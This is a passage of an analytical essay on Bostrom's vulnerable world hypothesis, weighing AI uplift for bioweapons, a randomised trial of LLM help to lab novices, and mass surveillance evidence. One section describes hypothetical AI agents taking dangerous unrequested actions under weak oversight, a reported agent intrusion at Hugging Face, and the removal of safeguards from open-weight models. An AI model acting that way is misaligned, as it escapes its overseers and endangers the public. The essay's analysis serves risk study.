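
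The derivation also counts how many people must use a weapon without allowing for failed attempts. Suppose ten people can each attempt an attack that succeeds one time in a hundred, and a single success is enough for catastrophe. The chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6 per cent. With five people it is 4.9 per cent, so halving the number of attackers nearly halves the risk. Bostrom could fairly reply that he is averaging over many possible weapons, including some so easy to use that halving the number of attackers would be useless. But then his 5 or 10 per cent describes an average over imagined technologies. For a particular weapon that is hard to make, reducing the number of people who want it could be one of the best measures available.

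This point is stronger if attacks require teamwork, and Ćirković thinks even Type-1 attacks probably need some minimum number of people who can coordinate. If an attack takes five people who must find one another, halving the pool reduces the number of possible five-person teams about 32-fold. AI could weaken this protection by doing the teammates' work, so that a plotter would not have to recruit anyone who might inform on him.

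If a dangerous technology stays available and a fixed share of willing people try it each year, halving the number of willing people would also roughly double the time before the first success. The total risk over centuries may barely change, but the extra years could be enough to develop a vaccine or a better detector.

The same logarithm limits the damage from Ćirković's vicious circle. If halving the number of willing people removes only about a twelfth of the risk, doubling that number through oppressive policing adds a similarly small amount. Anyone who uses the even spread to dismiss deradicalisation must therefore treat the backlash as minor too.

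### What AI did for novices in a laboratory

People most often expect AI to increase the share of people capable of mass destruction in biology, and the best public test of that expectation is a randomised trial. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on lab experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped lab. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet alone.

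Everyone received goals but no instructions. They had to work out the procedures and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Together, the tasks modelled how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus that makes cells glow green. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), against five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference easily explained by chance. AI users did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding against 55 per cent, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks in a statistical model, the researchers estimated that AI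 multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62.

The trial suggests a modest benefit but was too small to measure it precisely. The researchers had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With the far lower rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The null result is therefore weak evidence that AI has no effect, and somewhat better evidence against a very large effect.

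Before the results came in, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in prediction contests) expected completion rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. They overestimated both how easy the work was and how much AI would help. Much of the concern about AI and bioweapons is based on the same kind of expert judgement.

### Why knowledge did not turn into success

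LLMs look far more dangerous on written tests than they did in that laboratory. SecureBio, a non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published in May 2026, leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took. Novices with LLMs scored 28 per cent. The latest models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent, about as well as teams of top virologists.

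Novices with AI scored about half as high as AI alone, although newer models may account for part of the gap. Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice can't tell a wrong answer from a right one and doesn't know what to ask next. In the trial, participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

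That last detail fits a popular explanation that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skills people learn by watching and practising. But the models also frequently proposed incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that incorrect advice was common enough to suggest that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, according to a November 2026 summary by Homeland Security Newswire.

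How long the trial's result will hold depends partly on why the novices failed. Better models might not change much if the main reason was that text can't teach manual skill, but a more accurate model would help novices more if they failed because the models were wrong. The trial began with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, which their makers have since superseded, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case for frontier models.

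Evidence about planning is more worrying. According to Hindustan Times, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. Two RAND scientists showed the same month that commercially available models could help with the hardest stage of assembling poliovirus RNA. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all strengthened their precautions during 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. That uncertainty is a sensible basis for precautions, but it reflects the limits of the companies' tests and does not establish that anyone has gained the ability.

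### A chain of difficult steps

Making a virus is only part of making a weapon. Hong and colleagues' study left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera lists further obstacles, including stabilising, testing and deploying the organism. She argues that AI helps substantially with finding information, but that most of the rest is physical work that varies from one organism to another.

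Her central argument is that a plan with many steps is likely to fail because every step has to work. If each of seven steps has a 50 per cent chance of working, the whole plan succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. Help with one or two steps still leaves the odds low, so an unskilled person without very substantial resources will find it nearly impossible to finish.

This is reassuring about one attacker, but Bostrom is worried about 8,000. Seven steps at 50 per cent each give a success rate of 1 in 128, so if all 8,000 people made one attempt, about 62 would succeed. The success rate at each step would have to be much lower for all the attempts to be likely to fail. At 20 per cent per step, the expected number of successes would be 0.1, with about a 10 per cent chance of at least one. If AI raised every step to 30 per cent, that chance would rise to about 83 per cent, because the improvements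 multiply across the steps.

These figures show how sensitive the answer is and are not a forecast. Most people willing to cause such harm would never begin a project that takes months of laboratory work, and the steps are not independent, since a person who is good at one is likely to be good at the next. For example, three separate 1.4-fold improvements would multiply to almost threefold, but the researchers' modelled estimate for the three core tasks together in the trial was only about 1.3-fold, again with a wide margin of error.

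Five of the 76 people in the internet group produced a virus in eight weeks with no AI and no teacher. They had a stocked laboratory and ready-made DNA parts, and Olvera notes that the virus was simpler than influenza. Even so, the result suggests that limited access to equipment and materials was protecting the world at least as much as lack of knowledge was.

### Experts and open-weight models

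It may be more important to watch experts than novices. Amodei also fears that AI will let people who already have expertise cause more destruction than they could before, which a trial with undergraduates can't measure. In terms of the derivation above, this would lower the number of people an attack requires rather than raise the number who are capable of one.

In August, Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that specialised AI models had helped compose complete working genomes, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infected and killed *E. coli* bacteria. These viruses attack bacteria, not people, and were made by skilled, well-intentioned scientists in well-equipped laboratories. The work shows that AI can go beyond retrieving textbook knowledge and propose new biological designs that function. It doesn't show that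 AI could design a virus capable of causing a human pandemic, which would also have to spread between people and overcome their immune defences.

How far such abilities spread depends partly on who controls the models. A company that keeps its model closed can refuse dangerous requests or cut off users, but it loses that control if it releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove. Hong and colleagues ran their closed models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, so their trial roughly measures how much an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards would have helped a novice.

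Open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones, which gives society a warning period. Once a closed model can guide a novice through a dangerous project, its developer can block that use, but this protects people only until an open-weight model catches up. In biology, the warning may be shorter than the lag in general ability suggests because, as Hindustan Times points out, a relatively lightweight model trained on good genetic data can design new bacteria-killing viruses or toxins. Such a model could become widely available while the best general-purpose models were still closed.

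### When the attacker is software

So far the attackers have been people, with AI assisting them. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions with software tools, could carry out an attack itself. In biology this remains hypothetical. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, an opinion piece from October 2026, found no public evidence that an agent had started a bioweapons project on its own, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen. It warns that an agent with a broad research goal, outside tools and weak oversight might take a dangerous step that its supervisors neither asked for nor expected.

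Computer networks are different, because breaking into one takes no laboratory skill. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on an intrusion by AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The neck-worn cameras in Bostrom's Panopticon record hands, objects and screens, but an agent can send commands from a data centre without anyone typing them. Finding the agent requires monitoring computers and network traffic instead.

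An intrusion into one company is far less serious than the death of 15 per cent of humanity, but such agents could change the number of attackers to expect. Bostrom's figure of one in a million depends on human variety, since among billions of people a few will want terrible things. Copies of one AI model do not vary in this way, so thousands may all avoid an attack because the model is disposed to, or all seek one because of a flaw. The number of attackers would then depend on a few developers' mistakes and on how many copies were running, and could not be estimated from human motives.

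One person commanding many AI agents could also have the labour of a large organisation without recruiting people who might have doubts or talk to the police. This could matter most in cyberattacks, where software can do nearly all the work.

### Whether a recipe for ruin exists

These estimates all concern weapons that people can already describe, but Bostrom's hypothesis covers technologies nobody has thought of yet, so evidence about chatbots in a laboratory can't refute it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap and immensely destructive procedures that are almost impossible to govern. He contrasts the vulnerable world hypothesis with a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which is that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even under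 present forms of government.

Nielsen says he implicitly believed in the friendly world for most of his life and now doubts it. He thinks many people accept it without noticing that it needs an argument. One argument is that if destroying the world were easy, it would already have happened by accident. He replies that accidents produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas someone who understands the science can search for the dangerous ones directly. He imagines a planet where grains of magnesium cover the ground under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Fire would be unknown there and would seem impossible, until the inhabitants learned enough chemistry to start one that consumed everything. Nielsen has only roughly checked the chemistry, but his argument doesn't depend on it. AI that speeds up research would speed up this kind of directed search, for good purposes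 as well as bad.

He also gives reasons to think that a recipe that would ruin one society might be manageable in another. Whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems, and fire is less dangerous where there are fire-resistant buildings and fire brigades. Some admirers of technological progress go further and argue that faster research is safer because it brings the antidote sooner. But the antidote must also be distributed. An attacker may need to release a virus only once, while defenders must get a vaccine to billions of people.

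Ćirković objects to Bostrom's urn metaphor. He argues that drawing balls at random fairly represents ignorance, but inventors build on existing methods in traceable steps, so researchers could map the possible technologies and find the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. He compares Bostrom's pessimism about giving up technology to that of a driver who doesn't know how his car works and decides it can't be repaired, when a mechanic would know which parts tend to fail. A map of possible technologies would at least replace the assumption that unknown weapons are equally likely with evidence about particular ones, and governments could then aim their controls at those.

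Ćirković accepts that the task would be enormous and puts the burden of proof on those who call it impossible. Nielsen raises a more awkward problem. He suspects that knowing a recipe for ruin exists may be almost enough to produce it. The weapons designer Ted Taylor once said in an interview that he knew a way to make a crude nuclear bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. A physicist who read it later worked out a design. Turning such a design into a bomb still required nuclear material, which is hard to make and which states control. A complete map of dangerous technologies would put many such hints in one place, and some of those technologies might require no scarce ingredient that could be controlled.

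## Would watching everyone actually stop the attacks?

For the threats Bostrom has in mind, the plotters a mass surveillance system misses matter more than the innocent people it flags. The best-known objection to such systems is that they overwhelm investigators with false positives, and the arithmetic behind this objection is sound.

### Eight million innocent people

Bostrom guesses that one person in a million would be willing to attack, which makes 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Suppose all of them are plotting, and a detector catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

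*plotters flagged = 8,000 × 0.99 = 7,920*

*innocent people flagged ≈ 8 billion × 0.001 = 8 million*

Only about one in a thousand people the detector flags is a plotter, even though the detector sounds accurate, because there are a million innocent people for every plotter. If there were 80 plotters instead of 8,000, only about one in 100,000 flagged people would be a plotter. The true number of plotters at any given moment may be closer to 80, since most people who would like to cause mass destruction never start preparing.

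Bostrom imagines governments locking people up whenever unreliable indicators suggest a greater than 1 per cent chance that they will try to destroy a city, which roughly matches his ratio of a hundred innocent prisoners for every plotter. Someone flagged by this detector has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter. To meet his ratio, the detector could flag at most 792,000 innocent people, a false-positive rate of about 0.01 per cent. Even then, governments would be imprisoning more people than live in many large cities. Bostrom also mentions a milder policy of barring people under weak suspicion from the equipment and materials they would need for an attack. That would be much easier to defend when nearly all the suspects are innocent.

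A false-positive rate also needs a stated time period, because a monitoring system screens the same people repeatedly. If 0.1 per cent is the chance of a false alarm in a year, the average innocent person sets one off once in a thousand years. If it is the chance in a day, the average person sets one off about every three years, and the system produces 8 million false alarms daily. If an officer needs 15 minutes to check each one, the world would need about 250,000 officers on duty every day, or one for every 32,000 people.

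That is affordable, so false positives don't make the High-tech Panopticon unworkable, provided a flag leads only to a brief look at somebody's video feed. But they make a flag useless as grounds for arrest, and officers who have dismissed thousands of false alarms in a row may also dismiss the real one.

### Why 99 per cent is not enough

Bostrom recognises that preventive policing would have to work with extremely high reliability. His own reasoning shows how high. He gives little weight to reducing the number of would-be destroyers, because halving it would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of Type-1 risk. But arresting an attacker and dissuading one have the same effect on the number who go through with it. A system that stops 99 per cent of attempts divides that number by 100, so by the same formula it removes this share of the risk:

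*log₁₀(100) / W = 2 / W*

*W*, the range in powers of ten, is again 3.9 for 8,000 willing people.

| Attempts stopped | Attackers left out of 8,000 | Type-1 risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 | 26% |
| 99% | 80 | 51% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 77% |
| 99.97% | 2 or 3 | 90% |

These percentages are averages over many imaginary weapons. If every remaining attempt succeeds, a system that lets 80 attackers through prevents civilization from being devastated only if the weapon would take more than 80 users to do it. With Bostrom's home-made nuclear bomb, the world would probably avoid devastation as he defines it, but could still lose 80 cities.

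Surveillance is therefore a general solution only if it is nearly perfect. If it is 99 per cent effective, it is still a partial measure, and Bostrom sets aside other measures for being partial.

Imperfect surveillance works better against weapons that are hard to make. If it stopped all but 80 of the 8,000 attempts at the seven-step project described earlier, and each step had a 50 per cent chance of success, there would still be a 47 per cent chance that at least one attempt succeeded. If each step had a 20 per cent chance of success, the same surveillance would cut the chance of at least one successful attempt from about 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Imperfect surveillance is therefore most dependable when the weapon is very difficult to build, which is also when controls on materials or equipment have the most opportunities to stop an attempt.

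It would also be hard to prove that a system was nearly perfect. A rule of thumb in statistics is that if a test produces no failures in *n* trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 3/*n*. To show that a system stops 99.97 per cent of plots, testers would have to stage about 10,000 realistic plots, and the system would have to stop them all. That is more than the assumed number of plotters, and the testers would have to imitate attackers whom hardly anyone has observed.

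### What past programmes caught

The best evidence on how well mass surveillance works comes from the United States. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. President Obama defended the agency's programmes by saying they had averted at least 50 threats, and the chairman of the House intelligence committee said they had stopped terrorist attacks 54 times.

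The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent bipartisan agency within the executive branch, checked part of this claim with access to classified files. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes a database holding five years of records of who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts could search it for a phone number once an NSA official had found reasonable suspicion that the number was linked to terrorism. They could then see the number's contacts, those contacts' contacts, and one step further.

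The intelligence agencies had listed 54 cases in which either this programme or another, known as Section 702, had "contributed to a success story". Twelve of them involved the phone records. For each of the 12, the board asked whether investigators could have got the same result by requesting particular people's records. It sorted the cases by what the phone records had achieved, putting some in more than one category.

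| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Helped to rank leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the US | 0 |
| Helped directly to discover a plot | 0 |
| Helped directly to disrupt a plot | 0 |

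The unknown suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist group but was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without the programme. The board could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

The board acknowledged that intelligence work is cumulative, so a tool can be valuable without supplying the one clue that stops a bombing. But it held that a programme affecting almost every American must offer something that less intrusive methods can't, and it saw little evidence that this one did.

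New America, a think tank in Washington, reached a similar conclusion from public records. Its report *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* examined the cases of 225 people recruited or inspired by al-Qaeda or similar groups and charged with terrorism by US prosecutors since September 2001, to find what had started each investigation. Phone records collected in bulk had played an identifiable part in starting at most 1.8 per cent of the cases, Section 702 in 4.4 per cent, and NSA surveillance under an unidentified authority in 1.3 per cent. Informants, tips from the community and other traditional methods started 59.6 per cent, according to a summary by PBS.

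The study also describes the case the government used to justify the phone-records programme. Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver in San Diego, had sent $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. Officials said the database let them piece together evidence faster, but the FBI waited two months to tap Moalin's phone after the NSA linked him to a number in Somalia.

Section 702 has a better record. Less than six months after the board's verdict on the phone records, it called the information from this programme "valuable and effective" in protecting national security, as the privacy blogger Dissent reported in *PCLOB* (2014). Nine years later, all five members still agreed that the programme was valuable, according to The Washington Times (2023), although two refused to sign the final report.

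The latest review, PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), credits the programme with helping to capture terrorists and defend critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. It also found that 63 per cent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025 drew on Section 702 material from the NSA, but this measures how much officials use the programme, not how many attacks it stops. The review is less authoritative than its predecessors because it is the work of the board's staff. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the board had only one member left.

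More specific claims are harder to check. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* cites a New York Times report that the US government credits the programme with helping to thwart an attack on a Taylor Swift concert in Austria in 2024. If that is true, the programme may have saved many lives.

But Section 702 is a poor argument for watching everyone, because the government must choose each target individually. Targets must be foreigners outside the United States who are likely to have relevant information. The programme also picks up Americans' messages with targets, and the FBI can later search for some of those messages. The benefit of these searches is less clear than that of the programme as a whole. According to the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, the board wrote in its 2023 report that the FBI "struggled" to show the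 searches' unique value in criminal investigations.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, a supporter of the programme, said in June 2026 that there were other ways to do the job, though he called them significantly more difficult. He was speaking after a short extension of the law had expired, as Tuccille reports in *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702 Surveillance Powers* (2026).

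### What secret successes would leave unseen

Public records may understate what surveillance achieves. New America counted only people whom prosecutors had charged in the United States. Its count would leave out a case in which a tip from the NSA led to an arrest in another country, or led agents to warn off a plotter without charging him. The researchers could not tell what had started the investigation in 28 per cent of the cases they did count, and some of these may have begun with secret surveillance. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because nobody records the attacks that people abandon for fear of being overheard.

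The oversight board's classified access fills part of this gap. The intelligence agencies supplied its 12 cases when they badly needed to show results, so they had every reason to include any attack the phone records had stopped. Secrecy had also made the programmes look better than they were, because for months the public had to rely on officials' descriptions of the 54 cases.

None of this tests the High-tech Panopticon directly. Analysts searching the phone records started from a number they already suspected and never saw what anyone had said. A system that followed everyone's actions and looked for plotters nobody suspected might find people whom searches of the phone records could not find.

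### What AI would add

AI removes the most obvious barrier, which is the human labor needed to watch everyone. Covering one person's 16 waking hours a day would take two eight-hour shifts, so watching everyone on Earth would take more watchers than there are people. Bostrom's hypothetical price of $140 per person per year is about 2.4 cents per waking hour.

AI could also improve accuracy by combining sources. Suppose one detector examines purchases, another examines messages and a third examines video. Each catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of other people, and the system acts only when at least two agree. If their errors are independent, the system misses two or three of the 8,000 plotters and flags about 24,000 innocent people, or three for every plotter. It easily meets Bostrom's standard, and by his formula it removes 90 per cent of the risk. The strongest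 argument for AI surveillance is that combining sources in this way can reduce both false positives and misses.

This result depends on the detectors making independent errors, and they probably would not. A virologist buys suspicious materials, writes about dangerous germs and handles them on camera, so all three detectors wrongly flag her because of her job. A plotter with a similar job has an innocent explanation for all three activities. If one plotter in a hundred has such cover, the system misses about 80 of them, and the share of risk it removes falls back to roughly half.

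Another reason for caution is that the oversight board found no concrete result that had depended on the programme's breadth, its speed or how long it kept records. The board did give a sensible account of how a broad database can reveal links that investigators would miss if they requested one person's records at a time. If a suspect often calls two people who also call each other at around the same times, all three may belong to one network. But New America concluded that the main problem in US counterterrorism was a failure to understand and share information that agencies already had. For example, officials knew that two of the September 2001 hijackers were in the country. AI might help a good deal with that problem without anyone collecting more data.

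Faster analysis helps only if somebody acts on it. In four of the board's 12 cases, the NSA quickly passed phone numbers to the FBI during an urgent investigation, but this did not help disrupt an attack in any of them. Bostrom's system would respond faster because it could send a drone or a police unit straight to the suspect.

### Plots that would still get through

How much time the police have depends on the weapon. Suppose a surveillance system has only a 10 per cent chance of detecting a plotter each day, and each day's chance is independent. It would have a 99.7 per cent chance of detecting an eight-week project in time, but only a 10 per cent chance for a project that takes one day. Surveillance therefore works much better against slow biological work than against a bomb that somebody can make in an afternoon or a cyberattack that software can carry out in minutes. But checking people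 every day also produces more false alarms. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent a day, more than 400 million innocent people worldwide would set off at least one alarm during those eight weeks.

Watching closely also doesn't help much if a crime looks like ordinary work. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices attempted the main steps of building a virus, using a harmless one. Cameras worn by the participants would have recorded much of what a bioweapon-maker does, and every alarm would have been false. Telling the two apart would require knowing which virus was being made and why. A laboratory test or a record of the DNA order could identify the virus, but the maker may be the only person who knows its purpose. The same problem arises in computing, where security researchers look for weaknesses in software just as intruders do.

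Countries that refused to take part would limit how much the system could reduce the risk. If states with 1 per cent of the world's population stayed out, about 80 of the 8,000 plotters would already live beyond its reach. Even flawless surveillance of everyone else could then remove no more than about half the risk, and less if other plotters moved to those states.

The system would also be an attractive target. An intruder could delete a flag, learn which behaviour triggers one, or set off so many false alarms that officers would overlook a real attack. Secrecy and vetting offer limited protection, as when one of the NSA's own contractors exposed its programmes. At Bostrom's rate of one would-be destroyer per million people, there is about a one in five chance that a force of 250,000 monitoring officers would include at least one. That estimate assumes would-be destroyers are no more likely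 than anyone else to apply for the job, although they would have more reason to want it than almost anyone.

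## Could the surveillance itself become the greater danger?

A tyrant in charge of the monitoring officers could turn the whole system on anyone he chose, and even one officer who wanted to cause destruction could let a plot through. Bostrom accepts that universal surveillance could do harm, and he lists several dangers without trying to weigh them against the benefits. A bad ruler could take over a finished system, or officials could use it in ways nobody had approved. People who know they are being watched could give up dissent and unusual ways of living, and a regime that sees every opponent coming might never fall.

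### Inheriting a finished system

A ruler who wants to watch everyone usually has to build a surveillance system first, which takes years and gives opponents time to notice. If an earlier government has built the High-tech Panopticon to stop bioterrorists, the new ruler only has to change what the software looks for. Keeping the system on standby does little to remove this danger, because the cameras and staff are already in place.

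The system would have to be safe in the hands of every later government as well as the one that built it. Suppose control passes to a new leader every five years, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being both willing and able to abuse it. Over a century there would be 20 leaders, and the chance of at least one abuser would be:

*1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent*

The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and strong courts might make it much lower. But the risk would be far higher for a worldwide system. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) cites a 2014 count in which autocracies ruled more than a quarter of the world's countries and more than a third of its people. In those countries, autocrats would install the system themselves, so nobody would need to capture it.

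A world government could run the surveillance instead, but Bostrom warns that this would create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured that government, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. Separate national systems make abuse somewhere more likely, but their victims can flee to other countries, which would be impossible under a worldwide regime. About 2.7 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them.

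### New uses for the same cameras

Function creep can happen without a tyrant, because officials who hold data that would help with a current problem have a respectable reason to use it, and each new use looks like a small step from the last.

The Panopticon's budget would depend on function creep. The argument for building the system concerns weapons that could devastate civilization, but Bostrom hopes that savings from ordinary law enforcement would pay for it. A government that relied on those savings would have a financial reason to resist a rule limiting the cameras to detecting such weapons.

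Bostrom limits his argument to suppressing acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. This limit is less protective than it sounds. Large majorities in many countries once strongly condemned sex between men, and the law made it a crime. Campaigners won the repeal of those laws partly because men had broken them, and the men's friends and relatives had seen that no harm came of it. If the laws had been perfectly enforced, very few people would have had that experience.

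An ordinary government, such as that of the United States, already has powerful surveillance tools. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines a federal crackdown on people protesting against immigration raids. Agencies match the protesters' anonymous social media accounts to commercial datasets that they have lawfully bought. Fake accounts run by AI join the protesters' group chats, so the police know whom to arrest before anyone takes to the streets. Ball, who worked on the Guardian's coverage of the Snowden leaks, argues that all the technology in this fictional scenario exists and is in wide use. He also links to a 404 Media report that police used number-plate cameras from the company Flock to track a man across state lines and create a pretext for searching his car for cannabis.

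Ball thinks that, until recently, a shortage of people to look at the data protected the public. London is full of cameras, but hardly anybody watches the recordings, and the NSA collected more data than it could analyse. AI removes that protection without any change in the law.

American law offers only patchy protection. Section 702, whose short extension had expired by June 2026, at least has an expiry date, so Congress has to vote again to keep a power it might otherwise leave alone. But the expiry date does not affect the records that agencies buy.

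Anthropic's failed talks with the Department of Defense were partly about this gap. But one supplier's refusal offers little protection if the government can go to another, and Axios reported that OpenAI's agreement with the department did not explicitly rule out combining purchased records. The government could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, in which case no supplier could refuse.

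### What people stop reading and saying

Bostrom expects that people who believe everything they do is recorded may become guarded and bland, and avoid saying anything that could attract an outrage mob or permanently damage their careers. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because researchers have to count things that people did not do.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used Wikipedia traffic to examine whether surveillance deters people from reading about sensitive topics. Penney chose 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism terms, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", on a published list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor the media. The study tracked the articles' combined monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell by nearly a fifth, from about 2.78 million before Snowden's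 disclosures in June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards. Using a statistical model that allowed for the existing trend, Penney estimated an immediate fall of about 995,000 views, or a third of the total for May 2013.

A general decline in Wikipedia's readership could have produced the same pattern, so Penney also looked at articles that seemed less risky to read. Views of a group of articles about US security forces fell much less, according to The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*. The article also cites earlier research that found only a 5 per cent drop in Google searches for sensitive terms. Both studies found a decline, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

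Penney had no true control group, since the disclosures could affect everyone at once. A war or an attack can also lead people to read articles about terrorism. He also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring online activity. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), the average was 2.62, slightly below the midpoint. This suggests that some readers change their behaviour but many do not.

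The readers in Penney's study were reacting to news about surveillance that was already under way. A secret programme deters people only once they hear of it or suspect it exists, whereas a camera worn around the neck would remind them constantly. Penney's data show that people became more cautious about what they read, but someone who avoids reading about dirty bombs has not necessarily given up any political activity, such as criticising the government.

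The study by Lichter and colleagues comes closer to measuring the social harm of living under surveillance. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and secretly reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. In the 1980s, informers made up about 1 per cent of the population. Lichter and colleagues examined whether places that had more informers still differed from places with fewer after the regime had gone.

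Simply comparing counties with more and fewer informers could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily where people were already distrustful or poor. The researchers therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of the borders between administrative districts. The central government made policy for all the districts, but each district had its own Stasi office, and some offices recruited more heavily than others. Neighbouring counties could therefore have similar economies and political institutions but different numbers of informers. To exclude local reasons for recruiting, the researchers used only the differences they could trace to district-wide recruiting practices.

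They compared counties whose density of informers differed by one standard deviation, which was more than a third of the average density. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers less, by a tenth of a standard deviation. They were also less interested in politics and less likely to say they would vote. They earned €84 a month less and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed.

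The effects on any one person are moderate, but they outlasted the state that caused them. They count against Bostrom's hope that better social control would create a climate of trust in which new kinds of cooperation could flourish. In the Panopticon, a friend's camera would record everything people said to him, making him an informer without his agreement. This weakens the reply that informers did the damage by betraying their friends and that cameras would involve no such betrayal.

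The study compared counties with more and fewer informers, but the Stasi operated in all of them, so it can't measure the total harm the system did. Because every county was in a dictatorship, it also can't show what the same amount of monitoring would do in a democracy where courts restrained the police.

### Whether a watched regime can fall

The worst outcome would be a tyranny that nobody could end. The economist Bryan Caplan discussed this possibility in a chapter of a book on global catastrophic risks edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. In his summary of the chapter on Econlib (2005), he found one consolation, that the leading totalitarian regimes had been fairly short-lived. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. In both countries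 the terror eased under new leaders from the same party.

In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, though he admitted that the figure involved guesswork. In a post on Econlib (2008), he added that people who turn to world government as protection against other catastrophes could easily be preparing the way for this greater one. His warning bears directly on Bostrom's paper, which counts such protection as a reason for stronger global governance but leaves open whether that reason outweighs the dangers.

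*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the end of past totalitarian regimes to outside forces, resistance at home, and drift in their values. Surveillance mainly helps a regime against resistance. If the regime ruled the whole world, it would have no outside enemies either. Drift would be the hardest to prevent. Surveillance could identify officials who were losing faith in the regime, but it could not keep the leader alive or guarantee that his successor would want the same things. Surveillance alone would therefore be unlikely to make a regime permanent, though it could remove one of the main ways regimes end.

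The best evidence on resistance comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with data on government purchases of facial recognition. The purchases included a 2018 contract with a police department in Heilongjiang for a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

They first tested whether unrest led officials to buy the technology. When unrest in a prefecture (a large local district) rose by one standard deviation, the police and other security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the following quarter, along with more high-resolution cameras.

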